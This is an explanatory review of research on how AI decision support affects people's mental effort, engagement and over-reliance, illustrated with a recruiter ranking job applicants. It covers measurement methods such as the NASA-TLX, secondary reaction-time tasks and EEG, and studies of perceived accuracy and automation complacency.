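# Why people think less when an AI system seems accurate, and how cognitive absorption competes for the same attention

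## What mental effort, engagement and absorption mean, and how they are measured

AI decision support is software that recommends, ranks or predicts something while a person keeps the final decision. Recruitment is a typical setting. A recruiter has 200 applications for one job and time to interview eight people. Without help, she reads every application, keeps the job requirements in mind and compares the candidates. With an AI system, she opens a list of candidates the software has already ranked and scored, and decides whom to invite. The software has done part of the reading and most of the comparing, but she still has to decide whether the ranking is right.

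She might spend the attention she saves on the applications near the cut-off, or on finding out why the system put a career-changer in 140th place. She might also stop thinking about the applications and invite the top eight. Her choice probably depends in part on *perceived accuracy*, meaning how often she believes the system is right, which may differ from how often it is right. She may also save less attention than it seems, because working with the software takes attention too. Researchers study these possibilities using several similar-sounding terms, and they often measure one thing and draw conclusions about another.

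### Load and engagement

*Cognitive resources* are the limited attention, working memory and effort that a person can bring to a task at one time. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers measure mental workload, describes two influential versions of the idea. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people divide a single limited supply of attention among their tasks, and that performance fails when the tasks demand more than the supply. Christopher Wickens later argued for several separate supplies. A driver can listen to directions more easily than read them, because reading and watching the road both need visual processing. On Wickens's view, the kind of help the recruiter gets matters, because a written explanation of a score draws on the same capacity as the written application.

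*Cognitive load* is the share of these resources that a task demands. *Cognitive engagement* is deliberate thinking about the decision itself, including weighing evidence and testing the AI's advice. Load depends on the task and on how much the person already knows, whereas engagement is something the person does. Screening applicants takes little effort when the only requirement is a driving licence, however conscientious the recruiter is. The load is much higher when every applicant for head of a research department sends thirty pages, but a tired recruiter may still skim them.

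Low load and low engagement look much the same from the outside, because both can produce a quick decision with little sign of strain. Suppose the AI ranking halves the recruiter's effort. The software may have removed work that no longer needs doing, such as screening out applicants without a licence. Or she may have stopped doing work that still needs doing, such as reading the applications that the software marked down. The decision suffers only in the second case, but a measure of total effort gives the same reading in both.

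Researchers do not reliably distinguish the demands of a task from the effort people put into it. Babaei and colleagues cite an earlier review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. Some equate workload with the demands on the operator and others with the effort the operator devotes, while a smaller group refers to performance. The same ambiguity can affect data from a rating scale that Fred Paas introduced in 1992, which is common in education research. *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement* explains that people use the scale to rate how much mental effort they invested in a task, from 1 (very, very low) to 9 (very, very high). Paas and colleagues define mental effort as the capacity "actually allocated to accommodate the demands imposed by the task", and they take it to reflect the actual cognitive load. That inference works as long as people put in roughly the effort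 a task demands. A recruiter who can accept a ranking with one click can put in much less, so her rating of 2 could mean either that the task was easy or that she neglected it.

*Cognitive offloading* means handing part of a mental task to an outside aid, such as a shopping list. *Reliance* means acting on the AI's advice, whether or not it is correct. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice. *Checking* is effort spent finding out whether a particular piece of advice is correct. A recruiter can offload a great deal without over-relying, as long as she catches the errors that matter.

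### Two accounts of the saved attention

One account holds that AI frees mental resources, which users then withdraw from the decision. In *Cognitive Offloading in Human-GenAI Collaboration*, Xu, Xue and Tarafdar (2026) developed a model like this from interviews with 45 working professionals. In their model, more offloading can lower engagement because people accept the output uncritically, and they then do less to compensate for the software's errors. Interviews are good for finding such a sequence, but they cannot establish that offloading caused the other steps.

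The rival account starts from *cognitive absorption*, a state of deep involvement with software, marked by immersion, losing track of time, enjoyment, control and curiosity. People in this state are absorbed in using the tool, so a recruiter could be absorbed in trying out filters and prompts without evaluating any applications. On this account, that involvement takes up attention and leaves little for checking the tool's output.

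Andrew-Essien and Queiroz (2025), in *The Implications of AI Augmentation in the Workplace*, combine AI assistance, cognitive load and absorption in one model. They expect AI assistance to affect absorption particularly when tasks are complex. They propose an experiment but report no results, so their hypotheses don't settle the dispute.

Both accounts can explain why the recruiter invites an unsuitable candidate because the software ranked him third. They differ on whether she had attention to spare. A stronger reason to look closely would help someone who has spare attention, but might do little for someone whose attention is already taken. To tell the two situations apart, researchers need measures that separate load, engagement and absorption, and the existing ones do so imperfectly.

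### Asking people about their effort

The most common measure of load is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988 after work with pilots. After a task, people rate six things on scales from 0 to 100 in steps of 5: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how well they think they did, how hard they had to work, and frustration. In the original procedure, they also compare the items in 15 pairs to weight each one. Later analysis found that the weights added nothing, and the recommended version now skips this step and uses a plain average of the ratings.

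Averaging the items is a problem for research on AI assistance because it merges load and engagement, which need to be separated. The mental demand item (how much mental and perceptual activity was required) concerns load, while the effort item (how hard the person had to work) comes closer to engagement. The performance item causes a less obvious problem, because people who believe they did well receive a lower workload score. A recruiter who accepts a wrong ranking and never notices will believe she did well, so her over-reliance would show up as a lighter workload.

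Babaei and colleagues describe other problems. Strain rises and falls during a task, and nobody knows how far a single rating afterwards reflects the peak, the average or the total. The scale is probably not linear either, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more work than 60. People in two samples did nothing but wait, yet their scores were 12.0 and 14.8, clearly above the minimum. Matthews and colleagues (2019) raise the more radical possibility that self-rated workload describes how operators see themselves and is only loosely related to what their brains are doing.

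Some studies of AI assistance use more specific questions. *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025), a study of note-taking, replaced the NASA-TLX with a scale that has separate ratings for the difficulty of the material, the load that comes from how a tool presents it, and the effort that goes into learning. It also logged what people did with the AI's notes, such as dragging them into their own document. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) measured the burden of the advice itself by asking 455 respondents how demanding it was to understand the AI, how hard it was to assess when to rely on it, and how much effort it took to see which of its information mattered. For the recruiter, those questions would separate the work of judging the ranking from the work of judging the applicants, but someone who never tried to judge the ranking would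 also report that it was no burden.

### Asking people about their engagement

Engagement has no standard scale like the NASA-TLX. *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025) used its own four-item scale for students using the chatbot, covering deep processing, effort, attention and strategy, because no validated scale for engagement with AI tools existed. Students' answers were consistent across the four items, which shows that the items are related but not that students who scored high thought more about the task.

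Fischer and Schraffenberger (2025) argue in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that evaluations of decision support focus almost entirely on outcomes, usually by comparing a person's decision before and after the advice, and that this reveals little about how the person reached it. Brain recordings and pupil measurements require equipment and expertise. The questionnaires that educational researchers use are cheap, but they cover course material and study habits. So there is no simple way to measure how much someone thought during a machine-assisted decision.

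Fischer and Schraffenberger propose a self-report scale, but so far they have only collected possible items. They adapted these from seven existing questionnaires used in education, healthcare and research on AI at work. For example, a question about whether students compared and contrasted concepts becomes a question about whether the system helped the user to compare and contrast options. Other items cover understanding the recommendation, considering different viewpoints and feeling in control of the decision. They have yet to shorten the list, build the scale and test whether it measures what it should. In their acknowledgements, they say that the difference between engagement and load has become clear to them only tentatively, and the field as a whole is similarly unsure.

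Fischer and Schraffenberger prefer items such as "The DSS helped me to evaluate the recommendation" (DSS stands for decision-support system) to items such as "I evaluated the machine recommendation", because they want to improve the design of systems. Their choice seems doubtful for measuring whether people withdraw effort, which requires items about what the person did. A recruiter who distrusts the system's ranking and reads all 200 applications herself is highly engaged, but she would truthfully answer that the system helped her very little. A colleague who read a fluent explanation and simply agreed with it might give the system the highest rating. A 14-item questionnaire by Drosos and colleagues comes closer to measuring effort, with items such as "I considered the possibility that the AI suggestion could be wrong". Fischer and Schraffenberger borrow from it but find that it focuses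 too much on the recommendation and too little on the rest of the decision, though that focus is hardly a fault when the concern is over-reliance.

The other weakness is that several of the proposed items ask whether users feel confident that they understand the recommendation and its risks. Fischer and Schraffenberger acknowledge that an overconfident person could score well without having examined anything, and they suggest balancing these items with others on reflection and alternatives. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI coding agent and planted hidden errors in some of its code. Participants who missed the errors were about as confident as those who fixed them. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, since participants who felt more thorough than usual generally had checked more. But differences between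 participants' ratings did not show who had checked more, so researchers who use these ratings to rank people may be measuring how each person uses a rating scale.

### Watching how long people take

Decision time is easy to record and does not depend on anyone's memory, but it is hard to interpret. If the recruiter spends six minutes on one application, she may have noticed that two jobs overlap by a year, gone back to the cover letter for an explanation and then asked herself why the software scored the candidate so high. Or she may have kept rereading a label such as "role fit 0.71", unable to work out whether it was good or bad or what it was based on, before giving up and following the ranking. The log shows six minutes in both cases, though she was weighing evidence in the first and confused in the second. Confusion adds load without much useful thought about the candidate. Short times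 are also hard to interpret, because an experienced recruiter may need only ten seconds to see that a legal qualification is missing.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study, participants spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they dealt with the hidden error as on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference may be time spent fixing the error. Participants who dealt with the error also spent a larger share of the task without typing, presumably reading or thinking. Typing speed and the amount of cursor movement did not distinguish those who dealt with the error from those who missed it, so a company that used them to judge engagement would have learned little.

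### Measuring spare capacity with a second task

Another way to measure mental load is with a secondary reaction-time task. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) used one with 20 computer science students who read program code with and without an AI chatbot. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and students pressed a button on the thumb as soon as they felt it. Because attention is assumed to be limited, the more the main task takes, the less is left for noticing the vibration, and the slower the response. Vibration suits a reading task because students can notice it without looking away from the text. White and colleagues discarded responses faster than a tenth of a second as accidental and counted anything slower than two and a half seconds as a miss.

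Because the readings are taken throughout the task, they can detect strain that people have forgotten or never noticed. In this study, reaction times rose with AI assistance, but the students' own workload ratings did not change significantly. One possible explanation is that the ratings mixed the assisted reading with the unassisted quiz, since the students filled in the questionnaire after a quiz that they always took without AI.

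Typing a prompt also delays the button press, regardless of what the person is thinking about, and in this study only the students with the chatbot typed. White and colleagues therefore removed the periods of typing, which made up 2.6% of the observations. Leaving them in would have raised the estimated slowing from 11.2% to 13.5%. Slow reactions show that something occupies the person, but no filtering can identify what. It could be the code, the effort of judging the AI's explanation, or switching between two screens. The task measures load, and it measures engagement only if the researcher has another way of knowing what the load consisted of.

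### Eyes, pupils and brain signals

Eye tracking records where people look and for how long. If the recruiter never looks at an application, she has not read it, so gaze can be strong evidence that someone did not read something. It is weaker evidence that they did, since people can rest their eyes on a paragraph and take in nothing. In the coding study, the finer gaze patterns were inconsistent. Across all participants, people who dealt with the hidden errors had fewer fixations per minute (a fixation is a pause of the eye on one point). But among the 16 who dealt with one such error and missed another, dealing with the error was associated with more fixations per minute. Heart and breathing data from a smartwatch did not distinguish success from failure.

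Pupils widen with mental effort but also in dimmer light, so using pupil size to measure effort requires controlled conditions and a baseline. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) combined pupil size with self-rated effort and difficulty. On the last of three tasks, AI-assisted students had smaller pupils relative to baseline than students working alone, which is equally consistent with the task being easier and with the students having stopped trying.

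Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. One common index divides the strength of theta waves by that of the somewhat faster alpha waves, because theta rises and alpha falls as a task becomes more demanding. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) interprets a higher ratio as greater cognitive engagement. This infers engagement from mental load, as people may also do with effort ratings. The study's starting hypothesis is that AI reduces the effort of producing a solution but increases the work of evaluating one. If both happen, they push the ratio in opposite directions, so it could stay the same even when what the person is thinking about has changed a lot. EEG is also expensive, difficult to set up and sensitive to electrical and muscular noise, which helps explain why questionnaires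 remain popular.

### Inferring engagement from decisions

Researchers can instead look at what people decide. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. A passive user can score well on both measures. If the software judges 190 of the 200 applicants correctly and the recruiter accepts every judgement, she is 95% accurate but has accepted all ten errors. Her agreement rate of 100% would not show that the software had made any.

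Most of the experiments in the review therefore ask people to decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. The common cases then look like this for the recruiter:

| Her first judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance: she gave up a correct judgement |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance on the usual count, though she may only have repeated her own mistake |
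| Right | Wrong | Right | She held to a correct judgement against wrong advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected her |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement, with no sign of whether the advice played any part |

Two measures use the cases in which the recruiter and the AI at first disagreed. One is the share of wrong advice she resisted when her own first judgement was right, and the other is the share of right advice she adopted when her first judgement was wrong. These measure how well she tells right advice from wrong far better than an agreement rate does. However, they require her to write down her own judgement first, so she has already thought about the applicant before she sees the AI's ranking. In ordinary work the ranking is usually on the screen before she starts, so the experiments may find more engagement than there would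 be in an office. A wrong final decision also does not prove that she wasn't thinking, because she may have checked carefully and lacked the knowledge to see the error.

Combining methods would distinguish these states better than refining any one method. A recruiter who has withdrawn her effort should react quickly to a vibration and miss errors that researchers have planted in the ranking. An absorbed recruiter should also miss the errors but react slowly, while an engaged one should react slowly and catch more of them. Confusion would still look like absorption on both measures, so researchers would have to ask about absorption separately. White and colleagues used a reaction-time task with a chatbot, and Dissanayake and colleagues planted errors, but neither study did both.

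## Whether AI assistance reduces mental work

Before people can withdraw the effort that AI saves them, it has to save them some. The recruiter no longer has to read 200 applications, but she now has to tell the software what she is looking for, make sense of its ranking and decide whether to believe it. She does less mental work overall only if these new tasks take less effort than the work the software took over.

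### The work that AI removes and the work that it adds

AI can take over searching, calculating, comparing and drafting. In return, the user writes prompts, reads the output and judges it. The net effect on her load is a subtraction:

*net saving = work the AI takes over − (prompting + reading + judging)*

The software saves the recruiter a lot of mental work when she asks it to sort 200 applications by years of experience, since she types one line and spot-checks a few results. A chatbot may add work when she asks it whether one borderline candidate would suit the team. She has to describe the team, the job and the candidate, then read four paragraphs of advice and decide whether she agrees, and by then she could have made up her mind without help. If she supervises several AI tools, she does this extra work for each of them, which may be tiring in itself.

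Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, measured how long some of this added work takes. They had 836 US adults do short tasks either alone or with a chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The 24 tasks included naming an Olympic medallist, explaining how to boil an egg and editing a long text. They divided the chat users' time into writing prompts, waiting for the model and dealing with its answer. Waiting took about three seconds. Overall, prompting took about as long as dealing with the answer, but this varied by task. When people had to process or summarise information, prompting took 33 seconds longer.

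A logic puzzle had the opposite problem. GPT-4o tended to give long answers that used symbols, and people spent 114 seconds longer on the answer than on the prompt. One participant complained that it was "getting a bit abstruse" and asked for simpler terms. People with AI took 111 seconds longer on the puzzle than people who solved it alone, although participants who only predicted the times expected AI to save more than two minutes.

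How people use the tool also affects how much mental work it saves. More than 70% of the conversations in the study consisted of a single prompt and answer, and people copied 18.5% of prompts straight from the instructions. Others did much of the thinking before they asked, which left little for the AI to do. One person who had to name an Olympic medallist asked who had won a particular swimming race in 2016, having already thought of a sport, an event and a year. Another summarised an article and asked the AI to expand the summary.

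People may also keep attending to work they have handed over. Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese (2026) examined this in *Tracking Trust in Artificial Intelligence with EEG Measures of Visual Attention*. In their first experiment, people searched a display for a target line and reported its orientation, or they watched a simple algorithm, described to them as AI, do it and confirmed or overruled its answer. The researchers recorded the N2pc, an electrical brain response that is larger when someone directs more attention to a target. It was largest when people searched alone, smaller when they supervised an unreliable algorithm and smallest when they supervised a reliable one.

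In their second experiment, Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese tested memory. People memorised items on one side of a screen, either alone or while the algorithm was responsible for the other side. The researchers measured a brain signal that is stronger when a person stores items from the two sides more unevenly. The signal was weaker with the algorithm than when people worked alone, which suggests that they did not trust it completely and were also memorising items it was supposed to remember. It was weaker still when the algorithm was unreliable. The recruiter would be doing something similar if she asked the software to track the candidates' qualifications but also kept them in mind herself.

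The algorithm may still have helped, because the comparison group had only one side to remember. People who had to memorise both sides alone might have found the task even harder. The work is a conference poster, and Feldmann-Wüstefeld and Wiese report neither a sample size nor statistical tests in the abstract. It supports the idea that offloading is partial, but it doesn't show how much attention people still give to what they offload.

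### Why AI-assisted work feels easier

People generally report less effort with AI. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, participants answered five questions from the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after each task. On a seven-point scale, their average rating was 0.61 points lower with AI, and the reduction was statistically significant for 15 of the 24 tasks.

Yu and colleagues found no overall difference between the time people took alone and with AI. AI saved an average of 26 seconds on the harder tasks and no measurable time on the easier ones. People were significantly faster with AI on only three tasks: finding ten other words for "enjoy", summarising a long article and editing a long text. In these three, the AI produces a lot of material that a person would need some time to write. On at least 12 other tasks, people reported significantly less effort but were not significantly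 faster.

People overestimate how much time AI will save them. Yu and colleagues asked 401 people to predict how long the tasks would take. On average, participants expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task and a highly intelligent human helper to save only 17. Their predictions for working alone were accurate to within about three seconds on average, but AI-assisted work took almost a minute longer than they predicted. Yu and colleagues call this the *speedup illusion* and suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time, since a task that feels easy also feels short. People who disliked thinking hard expected somewhat larger savings, but the study measured this dislike with two items from a longer questionnaire, and the result only just reached statistical significance.

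The illusion concerns time, and people can misjudge how long a task takes while still judging its effort correctly. Three minutes of typing a request and reading a list may well be less strenuous than three minutes of trying to remember ten Olympic medallists. So the lower ratings could reflect a real drop in mental load, but they could also reflect greater comfort. Only two of the five questions were about mental demand and effort, so a chatbot that made people feel more successful or less stressed would lower the average even if they thought just as hard.

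*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* avoids this problem by asking about effort and difficulty separately. In that experiment, 55 computer science students wrote three short programs in C, each harder than the last. Twenty-nine had ChatGPT, and 26 had Google with its AI features switched off. On the first task, both groups rated their effort at about 2.9 out of 9. On the third, the estimated average was 4.0 with ChatGPT and 5.2 without it. The effect was barely significant after correction for the number of tests (p = .047).

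Students in both groups found the later tasks harder, with no significant difference between the groups in how much harder. So the ChatGPT users recognised that the problems had become more difficult but did not raise their effort as much as the other group did. The same paper cites an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in which students working with an AI agent also reported less mental effort but no less mental load.

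Of the students with ChatGPT, fifteen pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution, while fourteen wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. An average across both groups may describe neither well. One student asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and give hints instead of solutions, but the conversation kept repeating itself without making progress, and the student ran out of time on the second task. Using ChatGPT probably increased that student's mental work.

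Other findings are less consistent. Yu and colleagues cite one 2024 study in which AI reduced the effort people felt and another in which it made no difference. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues, in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers by 19%, although the programmers expected to be faster. The tools date from early 2025, so the size of the slowdown may be out of date, but the mismatch between expected and actual time resembles the one on short tasks.

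### When measured load rises

White and colleagues obtained a different result with the vibration task, in which slower button presses indicate a higher load. Twenty students each read six pieces of Java code, three with Google's Gemini chatbot on a second screen and three without it, and answered four questions about each piece without AI. They reacted 12.7% more slowly when reading with Gemini than without it, and missed more of the vibrations (about 7% compared with 3%). Students using Gemini still had to understand the code themselves, and they also had to question the chatbot, read its explanation and compare it with the code.

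White and colleagues' title, *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, slightly overstates their data. The students reacted more slowly, but their own workload ratings did not fall significantly. Yu and colleagues found lower ratings but unchanged times. Neither team showed the same people feeling less load while a separate measure showed more. People do seem to be poor at noticing the extra work of using AI, but the evidence that they feel less load while working harder comes from combining different experiments.

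White and colleagues also found that reactions were 6.9% slower in the quiz, after the students had closed the chatbot. If the extra load came only from operating Gemini, it should have disappeared by then. The researchers propose that students who had used AI had not traced through the code, so they began the quiz with a weaker understanding and had to work harder to answer. Some of the students' comments fit this explanation. About a quarter let the AI's explanations replace reading the code, and one "almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code".

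The explanation is plausible, but White and colleagues did not test it, because they did not measure what the students understood when the quiz began. Students answered equally well, averaging 3.22 out of 4 after reading with AI and 3.23 after reading alone. Those with a weaker understanding may have made up for it by working harder, especially as the code stayed on the screen. Students may also have been tired from the more demanding reading phase, or still adjusting after switching between two screens. These effects should fade during the two or three minutes of the quiz. A weak understanding should slow students who had skipped the code the most, and White and colleagues could check this in their existing data.

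Gemini slowed reactions by 8.9% on the shortest pieces of code, 15.2% on the medium ones and 9.5% on the longest. The gap was largest for the medium pieces because students without AI had an easier time with them, while students with AI stayed at about the same level. Using a chatbot apparently takes no less work when the code is easier. White and colleagues also found no sign that experience with Java reduced the slowing, but 20 students are too few to rule that out.

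Three features of the experiment probably made AI look more burdensome than it often is. Half the students never or rarely used language models, so some of the load may have come from unfamiliarity. All the students had to look back and forth between two screens, which a programmer with an assistant built into her editor can avoid. They also had to stay on the reading page for at least two and a half minutes, or three and a half for the longest code, so Gemini could not save any time for a student who understood everything after one minute.

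The minimum reading time matters because a reaction-time task measures load at a particular moment, while total mental work also depends on how long that load lasts. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, students could stop when they had finished. Those with ChatGPT took 16.4 minutes to complete the three tasks, and the others took 24.1. If each minute with ChatGPT had been 12.7% more demanding, like the reading phase in White and colleagues' study, the total work would still have been almost a quarter lower. This is only a rough illustration, because a 12.7% slower reaction does not mean 12.7% more load, but it shows how total mental work can fall even when each minute is more demanding.

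The pupil measurements from the programming experiment are weak evidence and neither confirm nor contradict the students' ratings. The planned test found no significant difference between the two groups in how pupil size changed across the three tasks. The finding that students using ChatGPT had smaller pupils on the last task came from a follow-up comparison that the researchers describe as exploratory. In both groups, pupils were also smaller on the second and third tasks than on the first, even though students rated those tasks as harder and said they were trying harder. Something other than effort was evidently affecting the readings, perhaps tiredness or growing familiarity with the setting, since every student did the tasks in the same order.

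### When help makes people try harder

Suppose the recruiter must choose among four candidates for a job she doesn't understand. After an hour she gives up and picks one more or less at random. If the AI then explains which qualifications matter, she might return to the applications and think hard about them. In that case, the AI has increased her mental work by giving her a reason to continue.

Molina-Perez, Cortes and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligent Tools on Decision Making*, may have observed something like this in a gambling game. Participants tried to collect as many points as possible by repeatedly choosing one of four decks of cards. In the simple version, each card won between 30 and 120 points, and people only had to find out which deck won the most points. In the complex version, 40 to 50% of the turns also brought a loss of up to 400 points. Each person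 played both versions with and without an adviser, making 100 choices in each of the four conditions.

The researchers told participants that the adviser was an AI tool, but it followed a script based on truthful information. It displayed the average wins and losses for each deck and made a suggestion on every turn. It first recommended trying each deck at least three times, then advised against the bad decks, and finally recommended the best one. Molina-Perez and colleagues estimated that someone who followed its advice would have found the best deck in fewer than 25 turns, but almost nobody did.

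In the simple version, people scored the same with and without the adviser but took longer to choose with it. They could easily see which decks paid well, so reading the advice only added time. In the complex version without advice, scores did not improve over 100 turns, yet people chose faster and faster. Several told the interviewers that no deck seemed better than the others. With the adviser, scores rose during roughly the first 30 turns but never reached the level of the simple version. Some people improved a lot and others hardly at all.

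Molina-Perez and colleagues expected the adviser to reduce brain activity, but in the complex version, electrical activity rose across most of the cortex when people had help and fell when they had none. In the simple version, it hardly differed between the two conditions. They attribute the result to people giving up without help and continuing to try with it. If so, the low activity without AI is a sign of disengagement.

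However, the adviser also put more numbers on the screen, and people need to process those whether or not they are more motivated. One of the increases was over the visual areas at the back of the brain, where extra reading would raise activity. Many participants said they thought the advice was wrong and ignored it, so some of the activity may have come from mentally arguing against the advice.

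The results for individual brain rhythms also conflict. Theta waves were weaker without the adviser, which fits the idea that people had given up. But alpha waves, which normally weaken as demand rises, were weakest in the complex version without advice, which would suggest that people were working hard. Molina-Perez and colleagues interpret the weak alpha waves as a sign of lower load, even though they associate alpha with relaxation and lower load. The falling choice times and the interviews are better evidence than the brain recordings that people had given up.

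The number of participants is also uncertain. Molina-Perez and colleagues report 54 in the abstract and methods but 27 in the results, and they describe no exclusions that would explain the difference. It is safer to assume 27, because they give that number for the analysis. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

Essay writing is different because most students can do it without help and don't usually give up. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* describes an EEG experiment in which 54 participants wrote essays with or without online help. Those without help showed the strongest and most widespread communication between brain regions. The gambling study measured overall activity instead, so the results can't be compared directly. But they make sense together if AI replaces thinking people would otherwise have done and prompts thinking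 on problems they would otherwise have abandoned.

### Which kinds of help lower the load

Better results with AI do not show that it has reduced anyone's mental load. In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues, 2025), 30 adults did eight activities over four weeks, and half of the adults had unrestricted use of ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group was more accurate at a crossword, trivia questions, a word-guessing game, and arithmetic and logic problems. It had no significant advantage in riddles, brainstorming or the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs. Everyone also took four parts of a standard intelligence test without AI before and after the four weeks, and neither group improved more than the other.

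Benítez and colleagues conclude that AI improved performance by reducing cognitive load, but they did not measure load. They acknowledge that the reduction is an inference and suggest that future studies measure it with a second task. Higher scores don't show that people worked less, because ChatGPT can answer trivia questions a person could not, whether her own effort goes up or down. The times don't show it either, since only the word-guessing game was significantly faster with ChatGPT. The experiment is evidence that people can perform better with AI without improving the underlying skills, at least over four weeks and in a small sample.

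AI assistance most plausibly reduces mental work when the user needs a finished product but doesn't need to know what is in it. A student who pastes a programming exercise into ChatGPT and submits the answer skips most of the problem, which is consistent with the shorter times and lower effort ratings in the programming experiment. The ChatGPT group also scored higher, 89% against 69%. Similarly, if the recruiter has to send 180 polite rejection letters, software can write them without her losing anything important.

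But the programming students were supposed to be learning. In a test immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT users recalled 41% of the material and the others 53%, and the gap was about the same two days later. The ChatGPT users had reduced their mental load partly by skipping the thinking that the exercise was for. Some of the gap could also be because they spent less time with the code. Similarly, if a recruiter uses an AI ranking instead of reading an application, she will still have to read it later if she has to explain her choice to a hiring panel.

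Help with understanding seems less likely to reduce load, at least for beginners. A user who wants to check an explanation still has to read the original, so she has two texts to read. White and colleagues found that most students used the chatbot for orientation and compared what it told them with the code. Their slower reactions may partly be a sign of careful work. White and colleagues acknowledge that a higher load can reflect deeper engagement, but they could not test whether that engagement helped because most students did well on the quiz.

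The evidence indicates that AI makes short, easy tasks feel easier but doesn't make them faster. It is unclear whether AI also reduces mental load, because Yu and colleagues measured effort only by asking people about it. Someone who finds prompting less unpleasant than remembering may sensibly use AI even if it saves her no time. She is mistaken only if she uses it to finish sooner, as many people apparently would.

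All these experiments used tasks that take minutes, and most participants had to write new prompts for each one. In an office, the recruiter can write one good prompt and apply it to 200 applications, so prompting takes almost no effort per application. This could save her much more work than any of these studies found. She still has to read and judge the output, which takes more effort as the amount of output grows. Any of the 200 positions in a ranking could be wrong, and she can avoid almost all the work of judging them by assuming that they are right.

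## What makes an AI system seem accurate, and how attention changes in response

The recruiter infers how often the software is right from its ranking, perhaps from a percentage beside each name, and perhaps from her memory of how earlier recommendations turned out. To find out whether believing the software is accurate makes her think less, a researcher has to change that belief and watch what she does. Researchers often only ask people how much they trust a system and how hard they think, and then look for a correlation.

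### The cues people judge by

A system's record on earlier cases is usually the most informative cue to its accuracy, as long as the user learns the outcomes. Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) found that people's trust in a music recommender was directly related to its accuracy (*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*). Listeners can hear whether a song suits them, but a recruiter using screening software gets less complete feedback. She will probably hear about it if the software recommends a bad candidate. If it marks down an excellent one, that person goes to work elsewhere and she never learns of the mistake. The software could therefore reject many good applicants and still seem to her to have made no errors.

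Developers often supply a *stated accuracy*, the share of cases the system got right when tested on new data. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reviews several experiments on such figures. In a speed-dating task, Yin and colleagues found that people agreed more often with a model when its stated accuracy was higher. The accuracy people observed during the task also mattered and could change the effect of the stated figure. Kahr and colleagues had people estimate jail terms in 20 legal cases and found that they relied more on a high-accuracy system. He and colleagues, however, found no significant effect of stated accuracy in a loan task.

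Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead, because it averages all the cases in the test. Suppose the software judges 180 of the recruiter's 200 applicants correctly, so it is 90% accurate. It could be right about 169 of the 180 people with conventional careers but only 11 of the 20 who changed careers. For the career-changers it would be little better than a coin toss, and the recruiter could not tell this from the overall figure.

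Displayed confidence is more specific, since it is the system's estimate of how likely a particular recommendation is to be right. It matches real accuracy when the system is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the recommendations it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Cau and Spano asked 288 people to decide on eight loan applications each. Some had no AI, and others saw its prediction, alone or with one of four kinds of explanation. High AI confidence made people rely on the system more and reduced their cognitive load. Cau and Spano had expected low confidence to make people reason for themselves.

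If the system's confidence is calibrated, people can sensibly save their effort for the doubtful cases. If it is overconfident, they are less careful when it is wrong. Displaying confidence also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Cau and Spano cite an income prediction experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which people followed the AI more often when its confidence was high, but there was no evidence that the scores made their decisions more accurate. They also cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, in which the effect of confidence depended on the model's stated accuracy, possibly because people treat stated accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate.

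Fluent wording is probably the weakest sign of accuracy. A colleague who knows little about a candidate tends to hesitate or become vague, so her manner helps a listener judge how far to believe her. But a chatbot can describe a qualification the candidate lacks as confidently as one he has. Xu and colleagues single out such hallucinations (false output presented as fact) as a risk that cognitive offloading can amplify. Ease of reading is also a poor guide to usefulness. In Cau and Spano's experiment, people found counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the decision to be different, harder to understand than other kinds. Yet these explanations improved the accuracy of their decisions overall.

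Early successes are a very small part of a system's record. A system that is right 75% of the time has a one in ten chance of getting its first eight cases right, and one that is right 85% of the time has about a one in four chance. A recruiter who sees eight good recommendations in her first morning has therefore learned little about which of these systems she has. She may still form a firm opinion, and research on aviation suggests that such opinions can be hard to change.

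### Steady automation and missed failures

Pilots and accident investigators worried about this problem long before recruiters had AI. They called it *complacency*, which NASA's incident reporting system defined as self-satisfaction that may lead people to stop being vigilant because they assume, without justification, that all is well. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance. In its two experiments, 40 people completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a PC. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 participants.

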